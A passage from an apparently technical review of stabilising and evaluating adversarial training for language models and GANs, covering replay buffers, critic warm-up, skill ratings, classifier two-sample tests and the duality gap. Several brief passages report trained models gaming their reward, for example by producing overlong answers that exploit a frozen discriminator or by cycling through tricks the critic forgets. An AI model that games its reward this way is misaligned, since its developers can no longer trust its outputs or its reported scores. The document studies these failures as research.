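Without the buffer, the hallucinated answer has a positive advantage, so GRPO makes it more likely and the student may return to its old mistake. With the buffer, both bad answers have the same negative advantage. Answers that the student no longer gives also stay in the discriminator's training data while they are in the buffer, so the loss still determines their scores.

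### The cost of remembering

Old answers also introduce a bias. Suppose the student now matches the teacher, with A at 80% and B at 20%, while the buffer still contains equal numbers of each. The ideal gap should be zero, but with ρ = 0.5 it is 0.77, and GRPO turns it into full-sized advantages that push the student past its target. A short buffer limits this bias because old answers soon drop out, but the critic also forgets them sooner.

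Ma and colleagues state this trade-off as a theorem. The buffer brings the discriminator's scores closer to the ideal scores for the current student if it reduces the variance of the discriminator's scores by more than it increases their squared bias. Ma and colleagues assume that the discriminator is right on average without a buffer, and that the buffer reduces variance. The theorem therefore gives a condition under which a buffer would help, but it doesn't show that real training meets that condition.

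Their other stability result concerns the shape of the discriminator's loss. With a buffer share of ρ, the loss is at least ρ times the loss on old comparisons alone. At ρ = 0.5, a discriminator that can no longer reject old hallucinations therefore incurs at least half of the resulting loss. The loss also keeps at least a share ρ of the curvature from the old comparisons. This is encouraging because curvature supplied the damping in Nagarajan and Kolter's analysis of GANs, but Ma and colleagues do not prove that the student and discriminator converge together.

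### The equal-compute comparison

Ma and colleagues ran both methods with three random seeds for each student. Both methods started from the same warmed-up models and used the same data order and settings. The table gives each judge's average score over the four sets of chat prompts, where 50 means an answer is as good as the reference.

| Student | Judge | Supervised fine-tuning | GAD | GAD with persistent negatives | Gain over GAD |
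|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen2.5, 72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen3.5, 27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Gemma 3, 27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen2.5, 72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen3.5, 27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Gemma 3, 27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 | 2.0 |

The gains of 1.0 to 2.0 points are small, but they are often as large as GAD's advantage over supervised fine-tuning. For the Qwen student, two of the three judges scored plain GAD within half a point of supervised fine-tuning. Persistent negatives scored higher in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set. Ma and colleagues caution that these are not 24 independent tests, since they share prompts, references and scoring instructions. Three seeds are also too few to estimate precisely how much the gain varies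 between runs.

All three judges are language models, which may favour longer answers. In the original experiments, GAD's students wrote longer answers than their teacher, so a comparison that controlled for length would be more convincing.

The discriminator also became steadier. Before each update, Ma and colleagues measured how often it scored the teacher's answer above the student's new one. Its average accuracy rose only slightly, from 89.4% to 90.3%, but the standard deviation over time fell from 8.7 to 6.8 points. The lowest accuracy rose from 41.4% to 46.1%, and accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times.

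These figures come from one run of each method. Even without a buffer, the dips affected less than 1% of the run's 748 updates. The two discriminators also judged different students, so some of the difference may come from the students' answers. In a separate test, both final discriminators ranked the same eight answers to each of 128 prompts. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.80, so the buffer had changed the order of some answers, and GRPO is sensitive to such changes. The test does not show that the changed order caused the higher scores.

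### Replay in RARO

Cai and colleagues removed RARO's components one at a time and retrained a 1.5B model on DeepMath.

| Version of RARO | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic does not reason before judging | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

Removing replay lowered RARO's score the most, to slightly below the 35.7% reached by supervised fine-tuning. The critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, as the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks that the critic kept forgetting. Eventually the critic labelled every comparison a tie, so every answer earned the same reward and the policy stopped learning.

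The paper describes all of these drops as significant, but the smaller ones could be noise. The choice of test problems gives each accuracy a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the difference between two versions has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points if the errors are independent. The 5.9-point loss without replay is more than twice that, but the 2.7-point loss without ties is about equal to it. Using the same test problems for every version should reduce this error, but the estimate leaves out variation between training runs. The collapse during training strengthens the case for replay.

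RARO keeps every past answer, but Ma and colleagues' buffer covers only 16 of 748 steps, so it cannot protect against a trick that returns after 100 steps. The shorter buffer may help mostly by smoothing the reward between updates, while RARO's longer memory prevents slower cycles. Neither team published a comparison of different buffer lengths.

In VARL, Damani and colleagues combine both kinds of memory, filling half of each discriminator batch from a buffer of recent answers and half from a "reservoir", a random sample of all the answers that passed the verifier since training began. RAL added a buffer only in its final experiment, on grant abstracts. Neither paper reports a run that removes only the buffer, so their results do not show how much it helped. Replay is not always enough to stabilise training, since RARO's poetry run oscillated even with a complete record of past poems.

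### Comparing answers and allowing ties

A critic can compare an answer with a reference through its loss or its input. In GAD, the discriminator scores each answer separately, but its loss depends on the difference between its scores for the teacher's and student's answers. When Ye and colleagues replaced this with the standard GAN loss, which classifies each answer on its own, the 3B student's score on the main test set fell from 48.9 to 47.9, and its average on three other sets fell from 47.9 to 46.4. Supervised fine-tuning alone scored 47.5 and 46.2, so the change removed most of GAD's advantage over it.

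R3GAN's loss compares images in the same way and produced more kinds of image than the original loss, so the idea has some support in both settings. Comparing answers probably helps because some prompts are much easier than others. A discriminator that classifies answers separately has to learn one threshold that works for every prompt, while the comparison loss cancels anything that shifts both answers' scores equally.

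RARO's critic compares an expert answer and a policy answer side by side. When Cai and colleagues gave it one answer at a time, accuracy fell by 4.4 points and the policy's reward became much noisier. Part of that noise probably arose because the critic had to label each answer "expert" or "policy", so an answer equally likely to be either earned 1 or 0 at random. RAL's judge also scores one answer at a time, but it returns a probability, so the same answer would consistently earn 0.5. RAL's success shows that a critic can work without the comparison if its reward is fine-grained enough.

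The tie option removes the same noise, but it can also suppress useful information. On mathematics problems, a critic that can identify the expert 52% of the time gets a higher expected reward by declaring a tie, for which the reward is 0.55. The policy then gets no signal, even though the critic's choices would be slightly better than chance. This may explain why the critic that did not reason before judging ended up declaring only ties.

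The exact rewards for ties seem to matter little. Validation accuracy was 42.0% with tie rewards of 0.55 for the critic and 0.6 for the policy. Changing the critic's tie reward lowered accuracy to 41.1% (at 0.52) or 40.7% (at 0.60), and changing the policy's lowered it to 40.2% (at 0.4) or 40.8% (at 0.2). These differences are all within the likely measurement error.

### Warming up both models

Ye and colleagues tested each half of GAD's warm-up on a 7B student by skipping either the student's supervised fine-tuning or the discriminator's initial training.

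| Training | Main test set | Three other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| Complete GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD without the student's warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD without the discriminator's warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

The discriminator's warm-up mattered more. Without it, GAD did worse than supervised fine-tuning and scored below the untrained student's 48.3 on the three other sets. Ye and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance between the models that left the discriminator unable to give informative feedback. GRPO may have made the problem worse. The discriminator's new output layer starts untrained, so its scores are close to noise at first, and GRPO turns that noise into full-sized updates.

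The student's warm-up addresses the opposite problem, that an untrained student's answers are so unlike the teacher's that the discriminator can separate them too easily. Skipping the warm-up lowers the score, but this may not be entirely due to the adversarial game, because the student also misses a whole pass of supervised training.

Damani and colleagues train VARL's discriminator alone for 20 steps before the policy's first update, but report no run without this warm-up. VARL's discriminator, like GAD's, has a new output layer to train. RARO's critic instead generates its verdict as text, which is probably why RARO works without a separate warm-up.

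### Pausing or slowing the critic

RAL and VARL both pause the critic's training when it becomes too accurate. VARL skips an update when the critic's accuracy on the newest outputs is 80% or higher. For RAL, Bou and colleagues use a running average of accuracy and limit how many updates in a row it can skip, so that the critic never falls too far behind.

The reason for this rule is clearest in VARL, which does not divide rewards by their standard deviation. If a nearly perfect discriminator scores two correct answers 0.01 and 0.02, their rewards differ by only 0.01, so the policy barely changes. A less accurate discriminator might score them 0.3 and 0.6, which would produce a larger update. RAL keeps the division, so small differences still produce full-sized updates, but the division also amplifies any noise in them.

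Neither team reports a run that changes only VARL's rule for pausing the discriminator, and GAD improves its students without such a rule. In Ma and colleagues' run, GAD's discriminator picked the teacher's answer about 90% of the time, but choosing between two answers is easier than classifying one. If the teacher's and student's scores are normally distributed with equal spread, 90% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 82% on single answers. GAD's discriminator therefore spends much of its training near the accuracy at which VARL would pause it.

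A long pause in updating the discriminator would be dangerous, because the student can learn to exploit it. Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator for two passes on answers from a warmed-up student, then froze it and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, roughly four times the length of the teacher's. Training the discriminator alongside the student prevented this.

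In RAL's grant-abstract experiment, Polyak averaging also slowed changes in the judge. One copy of the judge trains on new outputs. A second copy, whose weights are a running average of the first's, computes the rewards. It serves the same purpose as a target network in reinforcement learning. If each update moves the second copy a tenth of the way towards the first, about 65% of a lasting change reaches it within ten updates.

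In a two-player game, the delay can make circling worse. Suppose the generator in the Dirac-GAN responds to an average, m, that moves towards the critic's weight ψ at rate k. The velocities are then −am for θ, aθ for ψ and k(ψ − m) for m, where a is the strength of the coupling. The eigenvalues solve

λ³ + kλ² + a²k = 0

With a = ½ and k = 1, the eigenvalues are −1.18 and 0.09 ± 0.45i. Because the complex pair has a positive real part, the generator and critic spiral outwards, and their distance from equilibrium grows about 3.5-fold with each rotation. Without averaging, they would circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. If the critic also has a damping term γ, as with a gradient penalty, the system converges to equilibrium when γ(γ + k) > a², which here requires γ to be above about 0.21.

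Old outputs in a replay buffer cause a similar delay in this example, because the Dirac-GAN's critic can only slope in one direction. Thanh-Tung and Tran's version, whose critic could reject outputs on both sides of the target, benefited from replay. A language model has far more capacity than either critic, and GRPO's updates differ from those in the example, so the calculation does not predict that averaging will harm RAL. It does show that a slower critic is not automatically more stable. Bou and colleagues used averaging and replay together, and their generator's fooling rate still dropped and recovered several times.

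### Changing the size or form of the updates

RARO has a rough counterpart to separate learning rates for the two players. Its policy and critic share one set of parameters, so Cai and colleagues balance the two by weighting their losses. The critic's loss gets eight times the policy's weight on DeepMath, twice its weight on poetry and equal weight on Countdown. On poetry, with a 1.5B model, validation scores were 66.2, 68.8 and 64.0 when the policy's loss got a third, two thirds and four fifths of the total weight. The best balance probably depends on the task, as it does for image generators. VARL used the same learning rate for both of its models.

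GRPO penalises the policy for drifting from the starting model. This restrains the policy rather than the critic, much as GAIL limits each policy update. Damani and colleagues report that Llama models did not train stably on story writing without this penalty, but they left it out on their other two tasks, which used Qwen models. Optimistic updates ended the cycling in small GANs, and they gave favourable results in one test on language models, in the APRM experiments.

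### Which remedies transfer?

The table shows whether developers tested each remedy by removing it or only used it as part of a recipe. A dash means none of these studies tested the remedy in that setting.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Image generators | Simulated control | Language models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay buffer | Forgetting and cycling | Reduced swings in Thanh-Tung and Tran's small example | In use by 2019, according to Ma and colleagues | Tested: adds 1.0 to 2.0 points to GAD and 5.9 to RARO | Transfers, but does not end all oscillation |
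| Comparison with a reference | Noisy scores, differences between prompts | More kinds of image in R3GAN | — | Tested: adds 1.0 to 1.5 points to GAD and 4.4 to RARO | Transfers, though RAL works without it |
| Tie option | Random rewards for equally good answers | — | — | Tested: adds 2.7 points to RARO, within the likely error | Plausible |
| Critic warm-up | Uninformative early scores | — | — | Tested: adds 1.8 to 2.3 points to GAD; part of VARL's recipe | Useful for a critic with a new output layer |
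| Generator warm-up | A critic that separates outputs too easily | — | — | Tested: adds 0.3 to 1.1 points to GAD | Probably useful |
| Selected critic inputs | Shortcut features | — | — | Tested: story summaries made VARL steadier than full stories | Useful when shortcuts are known |
| Pausing an accurate critic | Rewards too similar to learn from | Established practice | — | Part of RAL's and VARL's recipes | Unproven |
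| Polyak averaging of the critic | Sudden changes in reward | — | Established for value estimators, not adversarial critics | Part of RAL's final recipe | Unproven, and delay may worsen cycling |
| Gradient penalty | Circling and steep scores | Strong evidence for R1, or R1 with R2 | Helps, but simpler restraints often do as well | — | Transfers to control, doubtful for text |
| Separate learning rates or loss weights | A critic that cannot keep up | Proof under strong assumptions | — | Tested: the best of three weightings scored 4.8 points above the worst in RARO's poetry | Needs tuning for each task |
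| Limits on policy updates | Large steps on a noisy reward | — | Part of GAIL's design | Reported as necessary for Llama in VARL's story writing | Probably useful for some models |
| Optimistic updates | Circling | Ended cycling in a small GAN | — | Tested: adds 6.0 points to APRM | Promising, from one study |

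## Does the adversarial loss show whether a system is improving?

An adversarial loss can't show by itself whether a system is improving, because it depends on both the generator and the critic. It moves in the same direction whether the generator improves or the critic gets worse. The Wasserstein loss has tracked image quality in some runs but not in others. Developers get better evidence by saving copies of both networks throughout training and scoring every saved generator's outputs with every saved critic.

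### Reading a training curve

Goodfellow and colleagues' proof that the loss measures a distance covers only an ideal discriminator. For any other discriminator, V is lower:

V = −log 4 + 2 × (Jensen–Shannon divergence) − shortfall

The shortfall is how much V would rise if the discriminator were trained to its optimum. A drop in V can therefore mean that the generated outputs are closer to the reference, or that the discriminator is further from its optimum.

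In the earlier example, the reference source produces output A in 80% of cases and B in 20%. Suppose a discriminator is trained to its optimum against a generator with the proportions reversed, so it scores A 0.8 and B 0.2. The table shows what happens if the generator then changes and the discriminator does not.

| Generator's share of A | V, old discriminator | Accuracy, old discriminator | V, ideal discriminator |
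|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.00 | 80% | −1.00 |
| 80% | −1.83 | 50% | −1.39 |
| 100% | −2.11 | 40% | −1.24 |

The generator in the middle row matches the source exactly, but the old discriminator's loss is most favourable to the last generator, which never produces B.

An accuracy of 50% is just as ambiguous, because it fits both a perfect generator and a critic that has learned nothing. A capable critic can also score 50% if it recognises 90% of reference answers but the generator has found a trick that gets 90% of its own answers accepted. Accuracy well below 50% is easier to interpret. An ideal critic never does worse than guessing, so the below-chance dips in Ma and colleagues' run of GAD must come from the critic's errors.

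A rising reward can mean that the outputs have improved or that the critic has not kept up with the system being trained, and the oscillating rewards in RAL and RARO probably reflect both. In GAD, the average reward can also drift when neither has happened, because adding a constant to every score leaves the discriminator's loss unchanged.

*A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs* (Grnarova, Levy and colleagues, 2018) describes GAN loss curves as largely uninformative because the generator and discriminator can each undo the other's progress. The paper adds that this makes it hard to decide when to stop training, especially on non-image data, where a developer may not be able to judge progress by looking at samples.

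### Does the Wasserstein loss track quality?

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If the reference is always 0 and the generator always outputs θ, the distance is |θ|, so unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it falls steadily as the generator approaches the target. The Wasserstein distance also equals the largest possible value of

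E_p[f(x)] − E_q[f(x)]

over all functions f whose slope never exceeds 1. In a Wasserstein GAN, or WGAN, the critic takes the place of f, and this gap between its average scores is the loss that researchers plot.

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) claimed in *Wasserstein GAN* that the critic's loss tracks image quality. They trained generators on photographs of bedrooms and updated the critic five times before each generator update, to keep the critic fairly close to its optimum. The loss fell as the images improved, both with a convolutional generator and with a plainer network. In a third run, which failed because the learning rates were too high, neither the loss nor the images changed. With standard GANs, the estimate of the Jensen–Shannon divergence rose or stayed near its maximum, even while the convolutional generator's images got better.

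This evidence comes from comparing smoothed loss curves with sample images by eye. Arjovsky and colleagues found the loss useful for checking their own experiments, but they did not claim that it could evaluate generators quantitatively. A critic with limited capacity may give an estimate that is far from the true distance, and nobody knows how far. The loss also depends on the critic's maximum slope, K, because the ideal loss is K times the distance. With K = 3, a generator at distance 5 would have a loss of 15, while with K = 1, a worse generator at distance 10 would have a loss of only 10. Losses from critics with different designs are therefore hard to compare.

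*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), which introduced WGAN-GP, reports a loss that converged on the bedroom photographs. But when WGAN-GP's developers trained large networks on only 1,000 handwritten digits, the critic overfitted. The estimated distance rose on the training digits but fell on digits the critic had not seen. The developers warn that "all bets are off" about image quality at that point. Held-out digits can reveal the overfitting, but the loss on them can fall even if the generator hasn't improved, because a critic that memorises its training digits also gets worse at separating new digits from generated ones.

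Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) raise a stronger objection in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*. They calculated the exact distance between two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, which was 41.21, and then trained WGAN-GP critics to estimate it. These critics got 300,000 updates, whereas a critic in normal training typically gets ten or fewer before the generator changes. Even after the researchers corrected for the critics' slopes, the estimates were only about a tenth of the exact distance.

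An estimate that was always a tenth of the true distance would still show progress. In Stanczuk and colleagues' experiment on faces, however, WGAN-GP's loss did not fall even though the faces improved. They explain that the loss reflects how well the generator is doing against its critic, not how far its images are from the data. A second method estimated the distance between batches of images very accurately but produced blurry faces.

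Even an accurate loss would not necessarily measure image quality. The distance in these experiments compares images pixel by pixel, which favours blurry averages. When Stanczuk and colleagues grouped similar images and used only the centre of each group, those centres were closer to batches of real images than other real images were. Batches are also far too small to estimate the distance well. For 20-dimensional data, the error is proportional to n^(−1/20), where n is the number of samples, so halving it takes about a million times as many samples.

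The two sets of results may differ because of the networks, the data or the method of limiting the critic's slope, but neither paper isolates the cause. The gradient penalty alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since WGAN-GP's loss did converge on bedroom images. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) still presents the link between lower Wasserstein loss and better images as a general benefit, which overstates the evidence. Within a single run, a falling loss is modest evidence of progress, but a flat loss doesn't reliably show that progress has stopped.

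A critic that estimates the distance badly may still train a generator well. *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* (2022) tested methods for training Wasserstein critics on pairs of distributions with known distances. The critics' gradients pointed broadly in the right direction, which suggests that a generator could follow them towards the reference distribution. The paper did not test this by training GANs.

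### Progress behind a flat divergence

Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017), in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, argue that a GAN can reach equilibrium without reducing a divergence at every step. In one experiment, they put the reference data on a line and started the generator on a parallel line. While the lines do not touch, the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum and gives the generator no gradient to follow. But a generator that maximised log D, as in most standard GANs, moved onto the reference line because its loss amplified the small differences in the discriminator's scores enough to provide a direction.

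Fedus and colleagues found that the generator matched the data less closely in spaces with more dimensions unless they added a gradient penalty. They measured the distance to the known answer and ran each setting 1,000 times, so luck is unlikely to explain the pattern.

They also varied the number of discriminator updates per generator update. Without a gradient penalty, 100 updates gave worse results than 1, 5 or 10. This fits Arjovsky and Bottou's observation that the generator's updates can get worse as the discriminator improves. A developer who trains the critic harder to get a more readable curve may therefore damage the training signal.

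### Steady wins in a cycle

A critic's verdicts can also suggest progress where there is none. Suppose a language model starts by padding its answers. The first saved critic, C1, learns to reject padding, and the first saved generator, G1, beats C1 by writing answers that are too short. C2 learns to reject short answers, and G2 beats it by inventing citations. C3 learns to reject invented citations but no longer rejects padding, so G3 beats it by padding answers again.

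The table shows how often each critic mistakes a generated answer for a reference answer, both in this run and in one where the critics still detect old faults and the generator really improves.

| Run | Generator | Fools C1 | Fools C2 | Fools C3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | G1 | 60% | 10% | 60% | 43% |
| Cycling | G2 | 60% | 60% | 10% | 43% |
| Cycling | G3 | 10% | 60% | 60% | 43% |
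| Improving | G1 | 60% | 10% | 10% | 27% |
| Improving | G2 | 60% | 60% | 10% | 43% |
| Improving | G3 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In both runs, each generator fools the latest critic at the time 60% of the time, so the training curves look the same. The runs differ only when G3 faces C1 and when G1 faces C3. G3 fools C1 60% of the time in the improving run but only 10% in the cycling run.

### Scoring the same outputs again

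The simplest check is to save some outputs early in training and score them with each later critic. The outputs stay the same, so any change in their scores must come from the critic. In the cycling run, the original padded answers would fool C1 10% of the time and C2 60% of the time, which would reveal the forgetting.

A fixed set of outputs does not cover faults that the generator develops later. In the Cooper experiments, for example, the policy learned to exploit the frozen reward model even though the model did well on a fixed test.

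Developers can instead take a new sample from each saved generator and apply a measure that plays no part in training, such as FID for images. This puts all the generators on one scale, but Borji (2021), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, points out that FID combines quality and variety in one number and usually needs more than 50,000 images to be reliable. The choice of software for resizing images can also change the score considerably. People can judge realism directly, but they can't look at enough outputs to judge variety, and they bring their own biases.

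### Every generator against every critic

Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues made full-sized versions of the table above in *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (2018). They saved 20 generators and 20 discriminators from one GAN trained on photographs of house numbers, and ran all 400 matches between them. In each match, the discriminator judged 64 generated images and a batch of real ones, and the generator won a point for every mistake. Including real images prevents a discriminator from looking unbeatable by calling every image generated, because it would get all the real ones wrong and the generator would win half the points.

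A generator's win rate is averaged over all the discriminators. In this run, the win rate rose during training much as a standard score based on an image classifier did.

The method should also work for language models, and the developer only needs to save each generator's answers, not the generator itself. If 20 critics each score 64 answers from each of 20 generators, they produce 25,600 scores. With a critic like GAD's, whose scores mean little on their own, a generator would win if its answer scored higher than the teacher's answer to the same prompt.

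A win rate depends on which critics are in the table. If 15 of the 20 critics come from the first tenth of training, the average mostly measures how well a generator fools weak critics. Skill ratings address this by estimating the strength of every player at once, as chess ratings do, so beating a strong critic raises a generator's rating more than beating a weak one. In Elo, the best-known chess rating system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 76%. Olsson and colleagues used Glicko2, a related system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

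Ratings also make it possible to skip matches. When Olsson and colleagues left out matches between checkpoints far apart in training, the win rate stopped being informative, but the skill rating still rose as the generator improved. Skipping these matches is risky in a run that might be cycling. In the table above, the cycling and improving runs differ only in the results of G1 against C3 and G3 against C1. Without those two matches, the results are identical, so any rating system would show the same improvement in both runs.

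A rating can hide a cycle even when every match is included, because it reduces each player to one number. In the cycling run, all three generators would get the same rating, and so would all three critics. The ratings would then predict a fooling rate of about 43% in every match, although the actual rate is 10% in some matches and 60% in others. Developers should therefore look at the whole table as well as the ratings, and check whether later generators still beat early critics.

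### What saved critics miss

Skill ratings are most useful where no standard measure exists. Olsson and colleagues trained a GAN on 70,000 hand-drawn apples and tried to track its progress with measures designed for images of house numbers. The classifier-based score rated the untrained generator highest, and a version of FID stopped improving after 1,300 iterations. The skill rating kept rising, and the researchers judged that the drawings kept improving too.

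The researchers also compared six image generators, including one that was not a GAN. Real images received the highest rating, and the generators ranked in the same order as on the FID-like measure, except for one model. But the best generator rated only slightly below real images, and the researchers suspect this was because the discriminators were not very discerning. Ratings can be compared only within the same tournament, so a team that wants to compare a new model with published ratings needs the original players.

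Each discriminator in these matches judged one image at a time, so a generator could win by producing the same convincing image over and over. Olsson and colleagues suggest letting discriminators judge whole batches instead. Discriminators can also be unreliable on unfamiliar outputs. When the researchers covered parts of real images with black rectangles, a few small rectangles lowered the rating more than covering most of the image did.

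Discriminator ratings can also become unreliable once the generator is nearly perfect. On a simple task that the generator mastered after 8,000 iterations, discriminators from later in training no longer gave useful judgements, even of earlier generators. When the researchers replaced them with discriminators that had trained against ten past generators, the ratings followed the true error again. A replay buffer applies the same remedy, but here the researchers used it only to fix the evaluation and did not change the generator's training.

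A table cannot reveal a fault that all its critics fail to detect. RAL's judges could not check whether the findings in a grant abstract were real, so adding earlier judges from the same run would not have exposed invented findings. Grnarova and colleagues search for faults more actively by training new opponents against the saved models, which lets them estimate the duality gap.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

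If a run oscillates, its result depends on which checkpoint the developer reports. Suppose a model's true accuracy alternates between 50% and 60%, and the developer tests 20 checkpoints, half at each level, on 400 problems. Each measurement then has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 measurements will average about 63.8%, although no checkpoint's true accuracy is above 60% and the average is 55%.

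Lucky measurements account for 3.8 of the 8.8 points between the reported result and the average. A developer can remove these 3.8 points by choosing the checkpoint on a validation set and reporting its accuracy on a separate set of problems, which gives about 60%. Bou and colleagues used one set of problems for both steps when they tested RAL.

The other 5 points are a real difference between checkpoints. A developer who can identify a good checkpoint can keep and use it, so reporting 60% is fair if the report explains the choice. But the developer can't tell from one run whether the next will reach the same peak. To find out, they have to repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of checkpoint, with several random seeds and report the average and the spread. If the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points, the standard error of the average is 1.7 points with three seeds and 0.9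 with ten. Reporting only the best seed would inflate the result again.

The same applies to settings such as learning rates. In their image experiments, Fedus and colleagues tried 27 combinations of settings for each model and reported the quartiles of all the results alongside the ten best. Reporting both shows whether a method usually works or only has a few good runs.

Evaluating on separate data does not remove a judge's bias. Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o both to choose GAD's reported checkpoints and to grade them. If GPT-4o favours long answers, for example, that bias could have influenced both the choice and the grades. Using a different judge for the final evaluation reduces this risk, provided that it does not share the bias.

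Selection can also become part of training. *Using Skill Rating as Fitness on the Evolution of GANs* (2020) keeps and breeds the generators and discriminators with the best Glicko-2 ratings, and the offspring inherit their parents' ratings. Those ratings are no longer an independent measure of progress, because the system selects for them.

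## Can a newly trained critic evaluate a finished system?

A newly trained critic can show that a finished system's outputs differ from the reference outputs, but it can't prove that they are the same. It has one advantage over a critic trained alongside the system, which is that the system has had no chance to adapt to it. The result still depends on how many outputs the new critic sees, how capable it is and which cues it uses.

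### Testing two samples with a classifier

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could come from the same distribution. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) show how to build one from an ordinary classifier. The developer freezes the generator, collects equal numbers of reference and generated outputs, labels them by source, and splits them at random into a training set and a test set. The developer then trains a new critic on the training set, and its accuracy on the test set is the result. If the distributions are identical, a critic can beat 50% only by luck.

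On n test outputs, the accuracy of a critic that guesses at random has a standard error of 1/(2√n), or 1.6 points for n = 1,000. A critic that classifies 1,000 balanced test outputs with 53% accuracy is about 1.9 standard errors above chance. Random guessing would do at least this well about 3% of the time, so the result is fair evidence of a difference between the two classes.

A result nearer 50% would not be evidence that the distributions are equal. Suppose a critic's true accuracy is 53%, and the developer reports a difference only if a critic that guesses at random would have less than a 5% chance of scoring as high as this one did. A test with 1,000 outputs then has a 60% chance of detecting the difference, according to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 2,400 outputs. A more capable critic might also find a difference that this one cannot.

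Even an ideal critic hardly improves on guessing when the only difference is a rare fault. Its accuracy is

½ + ¼ Σ |p − q|

where p and q are again the frequencies of each output in the reference data and from the generator. In the example where the reference source gives A 80% of the time and the generator gives it 20% of the time, this comes to 80%. But if a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a hundred times and otherwise matches its reference exactly, an ideal critic's accuracy is only 50.5%. A developer would need about 86,000 test outputs for a 90% chance of detecting that difference from accuracy alone.

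Accuracy discards useful information because it treats a score of 0.49 the same as 0.001. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the scores themselves and notes that a classifier's odds are proportional to the likelihood ratio, which is the basis of the most powerful test between two known distributions. If the critic is well calibrated, a few dangerous answers with scores near zero could reveal a difference that accuracy would hide. Reading the outputs with the most extreme scores also shows the developer what the difference is.

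Large samples create the opposite problem. With 100,000 test outputs, an accuracy of 51% is more than six standard errors above chance, but the difference may be too small to matter. Developers should therefore report the accuracy itself, not just whether it was statistically significant.

### Perfect accuracy from a trivial cue

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also used their test to compare image GANs. They trained generators of different sizes on photographs of bedrooms and faces, for between 1 and 200 passes through the data, and tested each on 10,000 held-out examples. Classifiers that worked directly on pixels separated real from generated images almost perfectly, however good the images looked. The generated images all contained faint checkerboard patterns that were enough to identify them.

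This correctly answers the statistical question, since the distributions differ, but it doesn't help choose between a good generator and a bad one when both score near 100%. Arjovsky and Bottou's newly trained discriminators had the same problem, reaching 100% accuracy even against a generator whose samples the researchers admired.

To measure how natural the images looked, Lopez-Paz and Oquab passed them through a ResNet, a network trained to classify photographs, and gave the newly trained critic only the resulting features. With these features, the results distinguished good generators from poor ones. The researchers acknowledge that they had no objective way to confirm the ranking, but suggest using it to choose between models and decide when to stop training.

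When critics reach nearly 100% accuracy on every generator, they also suggest measuring the area under each critic's accuracy curve as it trains. If one critic needs 50 updates to separate the outputs and another needs 5,000, the second generator's faults are probably harder to detect. The comparison is fair only if both critics start from the same weights and use the same training settings.

### The duality gap

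A fresh critic tests the generator against a new opponent. The duality gap extends this idea to both players by measuring how much they could gain in total if each switched to its best reply while the other stayed still. If one player controls x and minimises f(x, y), and the other controls y and maximises it, the gap is

max over y′ of f(x, y′) − min over x′ of f(x′, y)

The gap is never negative, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. In the earlier game f(x, y) = xy, with x and y between −1 and 1, the best reply to a positive x is y′ = 1 and to a negative x is y′ = −1, so the first term is |x|. Similarly, the second term is −|y|, and subtracting it gives a gap of |x| + |y|.

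At (1, 0), the loss is 0, the same as at the equilibrium (0, 0). But the gap is 1, because the second player could move from 0 to 1 and raise the loss to 1. If the players circle the equilibrium at a distance of 0.5, the loss swings between −0.125 and 0.125 and averages zero. The gap stays between 0.5 and 0.71, which shows that they are not getting closer to the equilibrium.

Grnarova and colleagues proved that, for a GAN with networks of unlimited capacity, the gap is at least as large as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the reference data and the generator's outputs. A small gap would therefore guarantee a good generator, but a large gap may result from a poor discriminator instead of a bad generator. So they also report the first term separately, which depends only on how well the best new discriminator does against the generator.

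Nobody can compute the best replies exactly, so Grnarova and colleagues estimate them by training. They copy both networks, train the copied discriminator against the fixed generator for a set number of steps, and train the copied generator against the fixed discriminator. They use separate data for training the GAN, finding the best replies and calculating the gap, so that the copies cannot score well by memorising the test data. To save time, the copies start from the current weights, so the copied discriminator is not strictly a fresh critic and may miss some of the same flaws as the original.

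On simple data with eight clusters, the estimated gap was 0.04 for a GAN that covered all eight and 13 for an unstable one that covered two. On handwritten digits, the gap curve for a generator that had collapsed to a single digit was flat but stayed above zero. The table shows results for four GANs trained on CIFAR-10. Lower is better for both measures.

| GAN | FID | Estimated duality gap |
|---|---|---|
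| Original loss, generator maximises log D | 28.65 | 2.36 |
| The same, with spectral normalisation | 22.25 | 0.21 |
| The same, with spectral normalisation and a gradient penalty | 23.46 | 0.23 |
| WGAN-GP | 72.23 | 4.53 |

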